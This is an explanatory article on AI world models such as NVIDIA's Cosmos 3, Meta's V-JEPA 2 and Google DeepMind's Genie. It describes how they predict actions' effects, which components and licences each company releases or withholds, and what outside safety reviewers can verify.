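# Open and proprietary world models: what companies release, what they keep, and what outside safety reviewers can check

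## What is a world model, and which parts of one can be released?

A world model is an AI system that has learned to predict how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Engineers use them to help robots plan, to train and test self-driving software, and to generate game-like scenes that people can move through. Among the well-known examples, anyone can download versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos and Meta's V-JEPA 2, while Google DeepMind keeps Genie on its own servers. These choices determine what competitors can build on and what university labs and regulators can check.

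### Predicting what a push will do

A robot arm's software has to choose a push that will move a cup on a table a little to the left, to the position shown in a photograph. A low push against the base might slide the cup across, but the same push near the rim might knock it over. A person can predict this without trying either. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how people reaching for a cup shape the hand to its expected weight before they touch it, though this anticipation is coarse and rarely pictorial. A world model gives the robot's software a substitute for this anticipation. It takes in recent camera frames and a candidate push and outputs a prediction of what follows.

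The policy, not the world model, chooses the push. The policy is the part of a robot, vehicle or game agent that selects actions. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) points out that a world model controls nothing until someone couples it to a planner or another decision-making component.

People use the term "world model" loosely. According to *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), some systems get the name because they predict video, others because they support planning, and others because they let users test policies. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, use a stricter definition. They require the model to predict how the future changes when the robot's action changes, so plausible video alone is not enough. Chatellier (2026), in *From language models to world models*, written for the French data protection authority's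 innovation lab, excludes the video generators Sora and Veo for much the same reason.

The cup example shows why the stricter definition is useful. Most recordings of people pushing cups show competent people, who seldom hit the rim. A video generator trained on them may show the cup sliding neatly whichever push it receives. Wang and colleagues treat this as confounding. Skilled agents pick actions that already suit the scene, so a predictor can reproduce the usual outcome without using the action. They propose a test that keeps the starting scene fixed, changes only the action, and checks whether the right things change in the prediction.

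### Two designs

A generative world model predicts the picture itself. Write oₜ for the camera frame at time t and aₜ for the action the arm takes then. The model learns a probability distribution over the next frame, given the frames and actions so far:

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₀, …, oₜ, a₀, …, aₜ)

It then samples a frame from that distribution. Feeding each new frame back in and sampling again produces a short video of the push. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the training objective as maximising Σ log p(oₜ₊₁ | o₀…oₜ, a₀…aₜ) over recorded sequences. Training adjusts the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) so that the frame that really came next gets a high probability. Many video models use a related objective, in which the network learns to remove noise from corrupted frames.

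A latent world model skips the picture. An encoder compresses the frame into a set of numbers, zₜ, and a predictor computes the next set:

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

Training minimises ‖f(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖₁, the total gap between the numbers the predictor computed and the numbers the encoder gives for the real next frame. An encoder that outputs the same numbers for every frame would allow a gap of zero, but the predictions would be useless. To avoid this, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) computes the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and *LeWorldModel* (2026) pushes the encodings towards a spread-out, bell-curve distribution.

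AMI Labs, the company that the AI researcher Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, defends discarding the picture on the grounds that much of what a camera records is unpredictable, so generative methods handle it badly. Assran and colleagues give the example of a grass field, where a pixel predictor has to place every blade but a latent model can ignore the grass and follow the ball. However, the rest of the system can't recover what the encoder drops. If the encoder discards the water level in a cup, a planner using its output can't allow for a spill. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the aim as a compression simple enough to simulate and rich enough to act on. The training loss alone doesn't show whether a model has achieved this.

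The designs also differ in how easily an outsider can spot a mistake in a prediction. Anyone watching a generated video can notice a cup sinking into the table. But V-JEPA 2 describes each frame with a grid of 16 by 16 patches and 1,408 numbers per patch, about 360,000 numbers in all, and an outsider can't see a mistake in them until someone builds a tool to turn them back into an image.

The boundary is less clear in practice than in the equations. Cosmos, a generative model, samples in a compressed space and decodes the result into frames. *Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses a coding agent to write an ordinary program that tracks objects and rules, and a video model only to draw the scene. In a system like that, the cup's position would be stored in a variable that a reviewer could read.

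### How a planner compares two pushes

A planner can use either design in nearly the same way. It encodes the goal photograph as z*, asks the world model for the outcome ẑ(a) of each candidate push a, and scores the push by its distance from the goal:

score(a) = ‖ẑ(a) − z*‖₁

A latent model supplies ẑ(a) directly. With a generative model, the planner samples the frames that would follow the push and encodes the last one. Suppose the low push leaves the predicted cup near its target and scores 0.2, while the push at the rim leaves it on its side and scores 0.9 (the numbers are invented). The planner chooses the low push because its score is lower. A real planner samples dozens or hundreds of candidates, keeps the best few, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats. The arm then carries out only the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again, which limits how much errors can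 build up.

Assran and colleagues tried both designs on a real arm. They trained the general Cosmos model further on robot recordings, then compared planning with it to planning with their own latent model, on a single graphics card. Choosing one action took four minutes with Cosmos, using 80 candidates per round, and 16 seconds with the latent model, using 800. The success rates for Cosmos and the latent model were 80% and 100% at moving the arm to a given point, 0% and 80% at picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere, and 20% each at grasping a box. Meta's researchers ran this comparison to support their own model, in one lab with few trials, and by their account nobody had reported controlling a robot with Cosmos before. The difference in computing time is convincing, but the success rates are weaker evidence of which design is better, and they describe 2025 models.

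Neither design sees far ahead. Errors accumulate as a model predicts from its own predictions, and *LeWorldModel* lists short planning horizons among its limitations.

### Content, training ground, test bench

Planning puts the world model inside a working robot. Three other uses do not, and most questions about release turn on them.

A world model can be content that people explore. In Genie, for example, the user presses a key or moves a camera, and the model generates the resulting view. Zhang and colleagues note that such models respond to interface commands and do not predict the motion of a particular robot's joints.

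A world model can also be used to train policies. The policy selects a push, the world model predicts the result, and a separate scorer assigns a reward. This loop runs many thousands of times without wearing out a robot arm or breaking a cup. Zhu cautions that the gains depend on the world model's accuracy, particularly in situations its training data did not cover.

Engineers can use a world model as a test bench for a finished policy. They freeze the policy, run it inside the model from many starting scenes and count its successes. The count is useful only if it reflects how the policy would perform in reality, so Wang and colleagues ask for evidence that the model ranks policies in the order real trials would, and that its predicted success rates match the real ones.

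The same flaw does different damage depending on how the model is used. If the model lets cups pass through the edge of a table, a player sees a glitch. A policy trained in the model may learn to push cups through the edge to earn reward, because training steers a policy towards whatever the model scores highly, including errors. When the model is used for testing, a policy can pass even though it would drop real cups on the floor.

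### The parts a company can publish or withhold

Developers can usually release some parts of a model and keep others. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), a classification backed by the Linux Foundation, lists 17 components of a machine-learning model. A shorter list is enough for world models, with the addition of post-trained weights and guardrails, which the framework does not list separately. Post-training is further training that fits a general model to one robot, vehicle, game or product.

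| Part | What it is for the cup-pushing arm | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | An account of the design, data and experiments | Criticise the method, or rebuild it at their own expense |
| Model code | The program that defines the network | See which inputs and actions the model accepts; run the weights, given the weights |
| Training code | The program that turned recordings into weights | Repeat the training, or post-train the model for another arm |
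| Data | Internet video and recordings of arms at work | Look for gaps, such as missing glass cups; check whether test scenes leaked into training |
| General weights | The model before anyone fits it to this arm | Run it, inspect its internal activity, alter it |
| Post-trained weights | The version that predicts this arm's pushes | Test the model that the product really uses |
| Serving software | The system that runs the model quickly and passes actions in and frames out | Reproduce the product's speed and behaviour |
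| Guardrails | Filters and rules that block certain inputs or outputs | Find out what gets through, and reuse the filters |
| Test results | Scores, ideally with raw outputs and failures | Compare the developer's claims with their own trials |

General and post-trained weights need separate rows because world models often learn about actions only in post-training. The general V-JEPA 2 model learned from more than a million hours of internet video with no record of actions. It can fill in a masked patch of a scene, but it cannot compare the effects of two pushes. The post-trained version gained that ability from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. An outsider with only the general weights could repeat this post-training because the recordings come from Droid, a public dataset. That would be far harder if a company had recorded the data with its own fleet.

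Several released parts are more useful together than separately. *LeWAM* (2026) compared its own model with *LeWorldModel* by running that model's released weights on a task of pushing a block into position, and by using its released code to train new weights for three other tasks. The paper could also decode both models' latent predictions into images and compare them with the recorded frames, which makes a latent model's mistakes visible.

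White and colleagues report that developers withhold data more often than any other part, and found few disclosures about guardrails. Developers often publish test results, but these tend to give little detail. Wang and colleagues say that downloadable weights are not enough to reproduce a study. They ask authors to also publish the action format, data filters, number of model calls, response time, random seeds and failures.

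### Open weights and open source

A model has open weights when anyone can download its trained weights, whether or not the code and data come too. Companies often call such a release "open source". By the standard that the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, set for AI in 2024, most such releases fall short. Its definition requires terms that let anyone use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to supply three things:

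- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete code for training and running the system;
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The same test applies to the phrase "open source weights", so a permissive licence on a weights file is not enough to make the weights open source. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network of open-source offices, lists the language models Llama and Mixtral as failing the test, and Pythia and OLMo as examples of open source AI.

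With open weights, a reviewer can establish that the cup-pushing arm's model mispredicts glass cups. To find out why, the reviewer also needs the data information and the code, which would show whether the recordings held no glass cups or a filter removed them.

Other critics think the definition is too lax, because it requires developers to describe all their training data but not to release data they cannot share. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argues that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. The Initiative defends this by saying that open source AI should also exist in fields such as medicine, where developers cannot lawfully publish the records. Video from homes and public streets probably raises the same difficulty for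 world models. Even so, a description of the footage is little help to a reviewer who wants to search it for one kind of accident.

Whether a model is open source also depends on its licence. White and colleagues cite a count in which nearly 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence. Some others have licences that forbid certain uses, so they are not open source even if the developer uploads every file.

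Free weights can also be commoditised, which is different from being open. A product is commoditised when several suppliers offer it at little or no cost, so having it gives no one an advantage. A single company's free world model isn't commoditised, because its users still depend on that company's licence and next release. If four companies gave away general models that predicted pushes about equally well, a robot arm maker would gain no advantage over its rivals by having one. Any lead would have to come from scarce parts, such as recordings of its own arms or weights post-trained on them.

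## What have companies released openly, and on what terms?

Developers who release a world model openly nearly always publish the weights and the code to run them. Fewer publish training code, and almost none publish the real footage they trained on. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, has released the most components. Its Cosmos 3, from May 2026, came with several sets of weights, post-training scripts, a safety filter and roughly a million synthetic video clips, but NVIDIA did not release most of the real recordings used to train it.

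The table lists the main releases. Tencent is a Chinese technology company and MBZUAI is a university in Abu Dhabi. MIT and Apache 2.0 are established software licences that permit almost any use.

| Release | Parts published | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Cosmos 3 (2026) | General and post-trained weights, code for training and running them, five synthetic datasets, a benchmark | OpenMDW-1.1 |
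| NVIDIA, Cosmos Curator and Cosmos Evaluator | Programs that filter training video and score generated video | Apache 2.0 |
| NVIDIA, Cosmos Predict 2.5 and Transfer 2.5 (2025) | Weights and code | NVIDIA Open Model License for the weights, Apache 2.0 for the code |
| Meta, V-JEPA 2 (2025) | General weights, robot-control weights, training code | MIT for most of the repository |
| Tencent, HunyuanWorld 1.0 (2025) | Weights and code for running them | Tencent's own licence, which excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea |
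| MBZUAI, PAN 2 (2026) | A generator with 29 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 |

### Cosmos before 2026

NVIDIA launched Cosmos in January 2025. The first generation consisted of separate models. Cosmos Predict generated video of what might happen next in a scene, Cosmos Transfer turned one kind of video into another, and Cosmos Reason answered questions about a video in text.

By late 2025 NVIDIA had replaced the first two with Predict 2.5 and Transfer 2.5. Predict 2.5 continues a scene from a description, a picture or a short clip. Transfer 2.5 generates video that follows a spatial guide, such as a depth map, in which each pixel records a distance. An engineer could take a depth map from a crude simulation of the cup-pushing arm and generate realistic footage of the same movements.

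People can still download these models. NVIDIA points developers to Cosmos 3 in its product summary, *LLM Info* (2026), and warns that some older repositories get only limited maintenance. The older code is under Apache 2.0, but the weights have separate licences, so a user has to check each model's page for its terms.

### One network for several jobs

Cosmos 3, which NVIDIA released on 31 May 2026, merges the separate models into one. The technical report, *Cosmos 3* (NVIDIA, 2026), describes a network with two halves. The reasoner takes in text and images and writes text. The generator produces images, video, sound and robot actions by removing noise. Information passes from the reasoner to the generator at every layer, but not back.

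To train the generator, NVIDIA mixes clean data x₀ with random noise ε:

x(σ) = σε + (1 − σ)x₀

The noise level σ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The generator receives x(σ) and learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the clean data towards the noise. To produce something new, it starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction.

The same weights can do different jobs depending on what starts as noise. If the arm's push is clean and the video starts as noise, the generator predicts what follows the push, which is what a world model does under the strict definition. If the video is clean and the push starts as noise, it infers which push produced the footage. If both start as noise, it generates a push and a video of the predicted result, so it also acts as a policy.

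Different robots use different formats for their movements, so NVIDIA converts them to a common one. If Tₜ is the gripper's pose (its position and orientation) at time t, the action is Tₜ₋₁⁻¹Tₜ, the movement from the previous pose to the new one. Each kind of body, such as a car, a single arm or a humanoid, has its own small input layer that feeds these numbers into the shared network. Someone with an unusual robot would probably have to train a new layer.

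The family has three sizes: Edge (4 billion parameters), Nano (16 billion) and Super (64 billion). Each is twice the size of the language model it is based on, because the reasoner and the generator have separate copies of the layers. For Nano and Super, NVIDIA started both copies from Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The generator's video encoder also comes from an Alibaba model, Wan2.2. Edge is the only size built on a language model that NVIDIA trained from scratch.

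At launch NVIDIA published Nano, Super and three post-trained versions, one each for making images, animating a picture and controlling a robot arm. The launch did not include Edge, whose model card lists a release date of 20 July 2026. NVIDIA also added versions of the image and video models that run faster because they need only four denoising steps.

### What NVIDIA published besides the weights

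A general world model's training data does not include a particular team's robot or cameras. In a blog post about open world models, NVIDIA argues that adapting a model to them requires access to the weights, a licence that permits changes, and tools for post-training. NVIDIA provides all three with Cosmos 3. As of August 2026, its code repository offered eight post-training scripts, each written for a machine with eight H100 graphics cards, which a university lab could rent.

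The script for the robot-arm policy is the most useful one for checking NVIDIA's work, because both the starting weights and the data are public. The data is Droid, which Meta also drew on for V-JEPA 2. NVIDIA counts 76,000 recorded attempts in it, totaling 350 hours. NVIDIA removed failed attempts and idle frames, then trained Nano to output the next 32 joint positions together with the expected video. An outsider could repeat this training and compare the result with NVIDIA's published weights.

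When NVIDIA trained the general model, by contrast, it deliberately kept unsuccessful robot episodes so that the training data would also show the effects of bad actions. This partly addresses the confounding that Wang and colleagues describe in recordings of skilled agents, but robot recordings made up less than a tenth of the action data.

NVIDIA's scripts for making the four-step models use public sample data, and NVIDIA states in the repository that the scripts are "not production-quality reproduction recipes". An outsider can use them to learn the method, but not to check how NVIDIA made the models it released.

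NVIDIA also published five datasets of simulated video, which it had made to cover situations that are rare in real footage:

- **Physics:** collisions, falling objects and collapsing towers, in 76,489 simulation runs with four cameras each.
- **Robots:** arms, humanoids and mobile robots handling objects, moving about and colliding.
- **Driving:** 264,000 clips of routine and dangerous traffic.
- **People:** 236,937 clips of human movement.
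- **Warehouses:** 122,952 clips, including encounters between people and forklifts.

The physics set has the most detailed labels. It records each object's mass and friction, along with its speed, rotation and displacement in every frame. NVIDIA also supplies the scene files, so anyone with its Isaac Sim simulator can replay a run exactly. A reviewer could use these records to measure how far a predicted collision differs from the simulated one. Because Cosmos 3 trained on this data, a fair test of that model would need new scenes made in the same way.

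Users should count the files themselves, because the technical report gives conflicting sizes for the robot set. An overview table lists 208,022 clips, while the detailed description gives 386,270 for the public release. The second figure matches the sum of the three task categories, but the listed sources add up to 395,627. NVIDIA does not explain the differences, which could be due to different versions or mistakes.

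The Cosmos-HUE benchmark collects human judgements of generated video, such as whether objects keep their shape and move plausibly. NVIDIA trained the reasoner on 13,500 graded answers from the same evaluation, so a high score on those questions would be weak evidence that the reasoner can judge generated video well.

White and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose much about guardrails, but NVIDIA publishes its guardrail for Cosmos, though users have to request access to the files. The guardrail blocks listed words, runs one classifier on the prompt and another on the video, and blurs faces. It is on by default, and NVIDIA documents how to turn it off in each program that runs the generator.

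### What is missing from Cosmos 3

NVIDIA calls Cosmos 3 "fully open" in the product summary and in the launch post on its developer forum. It is more precise on the first page of the technical report, where it describes the code as open source and the model checkpoints as open-weight.

The largest gap in NVIDIA's release is the training data. NVIDIA first trained the generator on 767 million images and 347.7 million video clips, selected from 7.8 billion images and 3 billion videos. The company describes the filtering in detail, including the thresholds for speech and background music, but says only that the footage came from "diverse data sources". The number of synthetic clips it published is less than 0.5% of the number of video clips used in this first stage.

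The data that taught the model about actions is mostly private as well. NVIDIA gives a breakdown of its 61,300 hours:

| Source of action data | Hours | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand movements filmed from head-mounted cameras | 41,300 | No, the dataset is proprietary |
| Driving logs from NVIDIA's own vehicle platform | 10,000 | No, the logs are in-house |
| Robot recordings | 5,400 | Yes, from the open datasets NVIDIA names |
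| Camera movements estimated from general video | 4,600 | No, NVIDIA has not listed the videos |

Roughly 84% of the hours therefore come from proprietary or in-house recordings. If Cosmos 3 wrongly predicts how a hand slips on a wet cup, an outside researcher can show the error but can't look for its cause in the hand recordings.

Cosmos 3 probably doesn't count as open source AI by the Open Source Initiative's standard, because NVIDIA's description of its training data, "diverse data sources," is too vague for anyone to build an equivalent system from. NVIDIA's account also cannot cover the data Alibaba trained Qwen3-VL on before NVIDIA used its weights for Cosmos 3.

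Even with a full list of sources, outsiders would still have to pay for the training. The first stage for Super used 17.86 trillion tokens (the small units into which the model divides text, images and video) and ran on 2,048 NVIDIA GB200 processors. The scripts in the repository all start from a finished model, which is more realistic for outsiders than training from scratch.

Some of the published results also depend on closed models. Cosmos 3's image version ranked first among open-weight models on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. For that entry, NVIDIA used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to write and rewrite the prompts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to criticise each picture, then submitted the best attempt. NVIDIA discloses this and publishes the scripts. The ranking reflects this whole process, so someone who downloads only the weights should expect worse pictures.

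In August 2026 there was also a smaller gap between what NVIDIA served and what people could download. NVIDIA's ready-made software container for the generator offered the weights in compressed formats, which need less memory, and used one of them by default. Downloads in those formats were still "coming soon". A reviewer testing the downloaded weights would therefore not be testing quite the same model as a company running the container.

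### Did disabling a guardrail end a user's rights?

The January 2025 pages for NVIDIA's earlier Cosmos models warned that anyone who bypassed a guardrail would automatically lose their rights under the licence, and mentioned no exceptions. The version of the NVIDIA Open Model License dated 24 October 2025 is milder, ending the rights of users who disable or weaken a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case".

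This clause was awkward for safety researchers, who have to switch off the filter that hides some of a model's output to learn what the model produces by itself. The October wording has no exception for research, so a cautious university lawyer might have told them to install another filter first, which would have kept them from seeing the unfiltered output.

Cosmos 3 has no such clause. It uses OpenMDW-1.1, a licence for AI models from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation announced that NVIDIA would adopt it for future releases of Cosmos and three other model families. The two licences compare as follows:

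| Subject | NVIDIA Open Model License, October 2025 | OpenMDW-1.1, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling a guardrail | Ends the user's rights, unless they put a similar one in its place | No clause |
| Permitted uses | Must be consistent with NVIDIA's "Trustworthy AI" terms | No restriction |
| Credit | "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" on a website or in documentation, even for a model that only trained on Cosmos output | Anyone passing on the files keeps the licence and existing notices with them |
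| Suing over patents or copyright in the model | Ends the licence, even for a counterclaim | Ends the licence, unless the other side sued first |
| Later changes | NVIDIA may update the terms to meet legal requirements | No clause |
| Territory | Worldwide, subject to export and sanctions law | No clause |

NVIDIA promised the new licence only for future releases, so anyone using Predict 2.5 under the October 2025 terms is still bound by the guardrail clause. Cosmos 3 users can turn the filter off with a single setting. In the repository, NVIDIA recommends but does not require extra validation, guardrails and safety analysis before anyone uses Cosmos 3 for safety-critical control.

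NVIDIA could enforce the clause only in part, because it could not see what people did with the weights on their own machines. But the clause gave the company grounds to act against a business that openly sold an unfiltered version, and OpenMDW-1.1 does not.

### Is OpenMDW-1.1 an open-source licence?

Dolan (2026), who runs the Linux Foundation's legal programmes, asked the Open Source Initiative on 13 August 2026 to approve the OpenMDW-1.1 licence, in *For Approval*. Dolan argues that older licences were drafted for software and may not clearly cover weights and data. OpenMDW-1.1 covers everything a developer chooses to distribute, under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law, and puts no conditions on what the model generates. NVIDIA had adopted it for 19 models by the time of the request. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), published on the licence's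 own website, counts 48 groups of models from 12 publishers under version 1.0 or 1.1.

The words "chooses to distribute" matter because developers don't have to include every component, as the Linux Foundation confirms in *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*. A company could release a file of weights under OpenMDW-1.1 and publish nothing else. So even if the Initiative approves the licence, that won't make Cosmos 3 open source AI, because the definition also covers code and information about data.

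Pamela Chestek, a lawyer who took part in the review, objected to a different passage of the licence, which makes users solely responsible for clearing other people's rights in the model. In *For Approval*, Chestek (2026) wrote that users cannot do this if the developer has not disclosed the training material. She feared that a court might read the passage as imposing a duty to clear those rights. A developer facing a lawsuit could then declare that a customer had breached the licence, and the customer might lose its business. The problem applies to Cosmos 3, whose users cannot clear rights in hundreds of millions of clips that NVIDIA has not identified.

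The foundation answered that the passage only allocates risk and that it could explain this in its published guidance. It later added in the *For Approval* thread that rewording the licence would not help existing users, because released models keep the text they shipped with. That is a fair point about past releases, but it doesn't justify keeping the wording in a future version.

The lawsuit clause also drew criticism. Apache 2.0 ends a licence only when the user sues over patents, but OpenMDW-1.1 also ends it when the user sues over copyright. A film studio that used Cosmos 3 and then sued NVIDIA for training on its films would lose the right to use the model. In the same discussion, Richard Fontana disputed a precedent the foundation had cited, noting that the clause in that earlier licence concerned patent lawsuits.

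### Meta and AMI Labs

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a smaller release than Cosmos 3, but it supports much of the same work. Meta published weights for the general model and for a version that predicts the effects of a robot's actions, along with the training code for both. Most of the repository is under the MIT licence, whose main condition is that people keep the licence notice when they pass the files on. The licence has no guardrail or territory clause. Meta has since published a successor, V-JEPA 2.1.

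The robot stage of V-JEPA 2's training is easier for outsiders to repeat than the first stage, because anyone can download the Droid recordings it uses. Meta describes the internet video used in the first stage but does not distribute it, so an outsider would have to collect it again and would find that some of it was no longer available.

Researchers connected with AMI Labs have released a smaller-scale project, *LeWorldModel*, with public weights and training code. Yann LeCun, who founded the company, is a co-author. Other researchers have already used the code to train the model on new tasks, which is better evidence that a release works than a developer's own description of it. But because *LeWorldModel* is a research model for simple control tasks, outsiders can infer little from its openness about what AMI Labs will do with a commercial model.

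### Tencent and MBZUAI

Anyone can download the weights for Tencent's HunyuanWorld 1.0, but the licence does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, so it gives people there no right to use them. They would need to check whether the licence for its successor, HY-World 2.0, has the same clause before building on that model.

Tencent's territorial exclusion obstructs outside review more than NVIDIA's old Cosmos guardrail clause did. NVIDIA's clause restricted one kind of test, but a European university that respects Tencent's licence cannot run any tests at all. The exclusion also fails the Open Source Initiative's requirement that anyone be able to use the system for any purpose.

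MBZUAI, by contrast, released PAN 2 under Apache 2.0, so a European lab can test it, change it and sell the result. Apache 2.0 requires slightly more paperwork than OpenMDW-1.1, because people who pass on a modified version have to state that they changed it. But unlike under OpenMDW-1.1, they keep their licence if they sue over copyright.

### Which parts are usually open

Companies release weights for their general models more reliably than anything else, usually with code to run them. Ant Group's LingBot-World, a large open release, has downloadable weights. Companies release training code less reliably, but NVIDIA and Meta both provide enough for outsiders to post-train their models for a new robot.

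Companies have released post-trained weights mainly for research equipment. Meta and NVIDIA both built the robot versions of their models around the arm used in the Droid dataset, so others could compare results. A company selling a warehouse robot would post-train on recordings from its own machines, so a reviewer can't assume that the public and private versions make the same mistakes.

Companies rarely publish their guardrails, though NVIDIA did with Cosmos. The data they release is either synthetic or from collections that were already open. NVIDIA can publish a simulated forklift accident without asking anyone's permission, but publishing footage of real workers is probably harder.

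Developers almost never publish the general video they train a model on, or even a full list of the video's sources. A reviewer can test how Cosmos 3 handles a thousand glass cups, but cannot find out how many were in its training data.

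## What do companies keep to themselves?

Some developers release no weights. Google DeepMind, which makes Genie, and Runway, which sells AI video tools, run their world models on their own servers and control who can use them. They also keep their training data, the software that makes the models respond quickly, and most of their test results private. In 2024 Google DeepMind published a detailed description of the method behind the first Genie, but since 2025 it has said little about how the newer versions work.

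### The first Genie

Genie turns a picture or a description into a scene that a user can move through. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained the first version on videos of people playing two-dimensional platform games. The videos did not record which buttons the players pressed, so the model had to infer the actions from the pictures:

ãₜ = encoder(x₁, …, xₜ₊₁)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = decoder(x₁, …, xₜ, ãₜ)

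Here x is a frame, x̂ a predicted frame and ã an inferred action. The encoder receives the next frame, but the decoder has to reconstruct it from the earlier frames and the inferred action. The encoder can output only eight different actions, so training pushes it to use them for changes that the earlier frames don't predict, such as a jump. After training, a player picks one of the eight actions and a separate network generates the next frame. Players have to find out what each action does, but its meaning stays the same from scene to scene.

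Bruce and colleagues also published a way to measure whether the actions make a difference:

ΔₜPSNR = PSNR(xₜ, x̂ₜ) − PSNR(xₜ, x̂′ₜ)

Google DeepMind published a score for how much actions affect the video that the original Genie generates, but did not include this score in its announcements of later versions. The score is based on PSNR, a measure of how closely two images match. It is the PSNR between the real frame and one generated from the inferred actions, minus the PSNR between the real frame and one generated from random actions. A model that ignored its actions would score about zero. Genie's design scored 1.91 on game videos and 2.07 on robot recordings.

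The 2024 paper gives the model's size (10.7 billion parameters), its training data (30,000 hours of video, filtered from a much larger collection) and its hardware (256 of Google's TPU v5p chips). Bruce and colleagues withheld the weights, the dataset and sample clips from it. They wanted to consult researchers and the video game community first, and to make sure any later release was "respectful, safe and responsible". They also described a small version that researchers with little computing power can run on a single mid-range chip.

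Outsiders could therefore study the method but not the model. This was a small loss at the time, because the first Genie produced about one frame per second and had a memory of only 16 frames.

### Genie 2 and Genie 3

Google DeepMind announced Genie 2 in a blog post in December 2024. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in a few sentences. One network compresses the video, and another predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the user's key presses. The post describes the training data only as "a large video dataset". It does not specify whether the actions in that dataset were recorded during play or inferred from the video, as in the first Genie, which is probably what a competitor would most want to know.

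Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and was the first version that people could explore in real time, at 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain that it generates each frame based on the session so far, without building a three-dimensional model of the scene. They do not give its size, training data or computing needs.

Google DeepMind first offered Genie 3 to a small group of academics and creators. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that its open-ended, real-time capabilities create new safety challenges, but they don't name any. Almost six months later, in January 2026, Google opened Genie 3 to adults in the United States who subscribed to its AI Ultra plan. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) acknowledge in *Project Genie* that this public version limited each scene to 60 seconds and left out some features announced in August, including changing a scene by typing an instruction.

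| Version | Architecture | Training data | Size and computing power | Safety testing | Who got access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (February 2024) | Full description, with a small version to reproduce | 30,000 hours of platform-game video | 10.7 billion parameters, 256 TPU v5p chips | No results in the impact statement | No public access |
| Genie 2 (December 2024) | Short outline | "A large video dataset" | No figures | No results | No public access |
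| Genie 3 (August 2025) | General principle only | No details | No figures | Work with an internal responsibility team, no results | A small group of academics and creators, then US subscribers |
| Genie 4 (October 2026) | Names of the Gemini models it works with | No details | No figures | Internal evaluations, no results | Trusted testers, then subscribers and developers |

### Genie 4

Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It adds sound and more realistic movement, and users can type instructions to change the weather or add a character. At launch, only trusted testers could use it, while others could join a waiting list. Google opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Developers can also use it through the Gemini API and Google AI Studio. The API could help outside testers most, because a script can send many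 prompts and save the results. It still provides only black-box access, meaning testers can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the model.

Google's figures for session length are hard to compare. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. But according to the product page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, users get "around a minute of continuous interaction". The product may allow shorter sessions than the model can sustain. Parker-Holder and Fruchter, however, had credited Genie 3 with a few minutes of consistency and a visual memory of about one minute. The claim that Genie 4 doubles the limit therefore makes sense only if it refers to that memory or to the 60-second cap. Without a published test, outsiders can't tell how much longer the new model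 stays consistent.

Google DeepMind lists several other weaknesses:

- Objects and details can change as a session goes on, particularly after several complicated edits or when the user moves around.
- The model struggles with scenes in which several people or agents interact.
- It does not reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.
- Written text is often legible only if the user's description includes the words.
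- The sound is not always accurate.

The first two weaknesses would be serious in a test of a warehouse robot, which has to keep track of boxes and avoid people.

Google DeepMind says it restricted access to Genie 4 at first because the model combines real-time generation with photorealism, and it wanted early feedback from testers. It also describes strict guardrails, internal safety evaluations and SynthID, an invisible watermark in all the video and sound that Genie 4 produces. It does not report what the evaluations covered or how often the guardrails failed. Google DeepMind also promotes Genie 4 for robotics simulations, but the stated aim of the evaluations was to prevent harmful or malicious content, not to check whether the model's predictions are accurate enough to train a robot.

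The testers had Genie 4 for 22 days before subscribers did, compared with almost six months for Genie 3. Google may have needed less time because it had learned from the earlier release. Google didn't publish the testers' findings with the launch, which makes it harder to judge whether three weeks was enough.

Google does not appear to have published a model card for Genie 4. A model card is a short document in which a developer summarises a model's design, limits and safeguards. Google publishes them for other products. The *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), for example, names the type of model behind Google's image generator and the inputs it accepts. A competitor could not work out how to build Genie 4 from a similar card.

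### Recordings that include actions

A competitor would first need video matched to actions. Bruce and colleagues note that internet videos rarely come with action records and that adding them afterwards is expensive. A car maker can log how far the driver turned the wheel as each frame was filmed. Robot logs can include joint positions, and a game studio can save every key press.

A competitor would have to run its own cars or robots, or attract its own players, to collect similar data. Near-crashes are rare, so a small fleet would take years to record as many as a large one. This difficulty probably explains why even developers that publish a lot, such as NVIDIA, guard these recordings.

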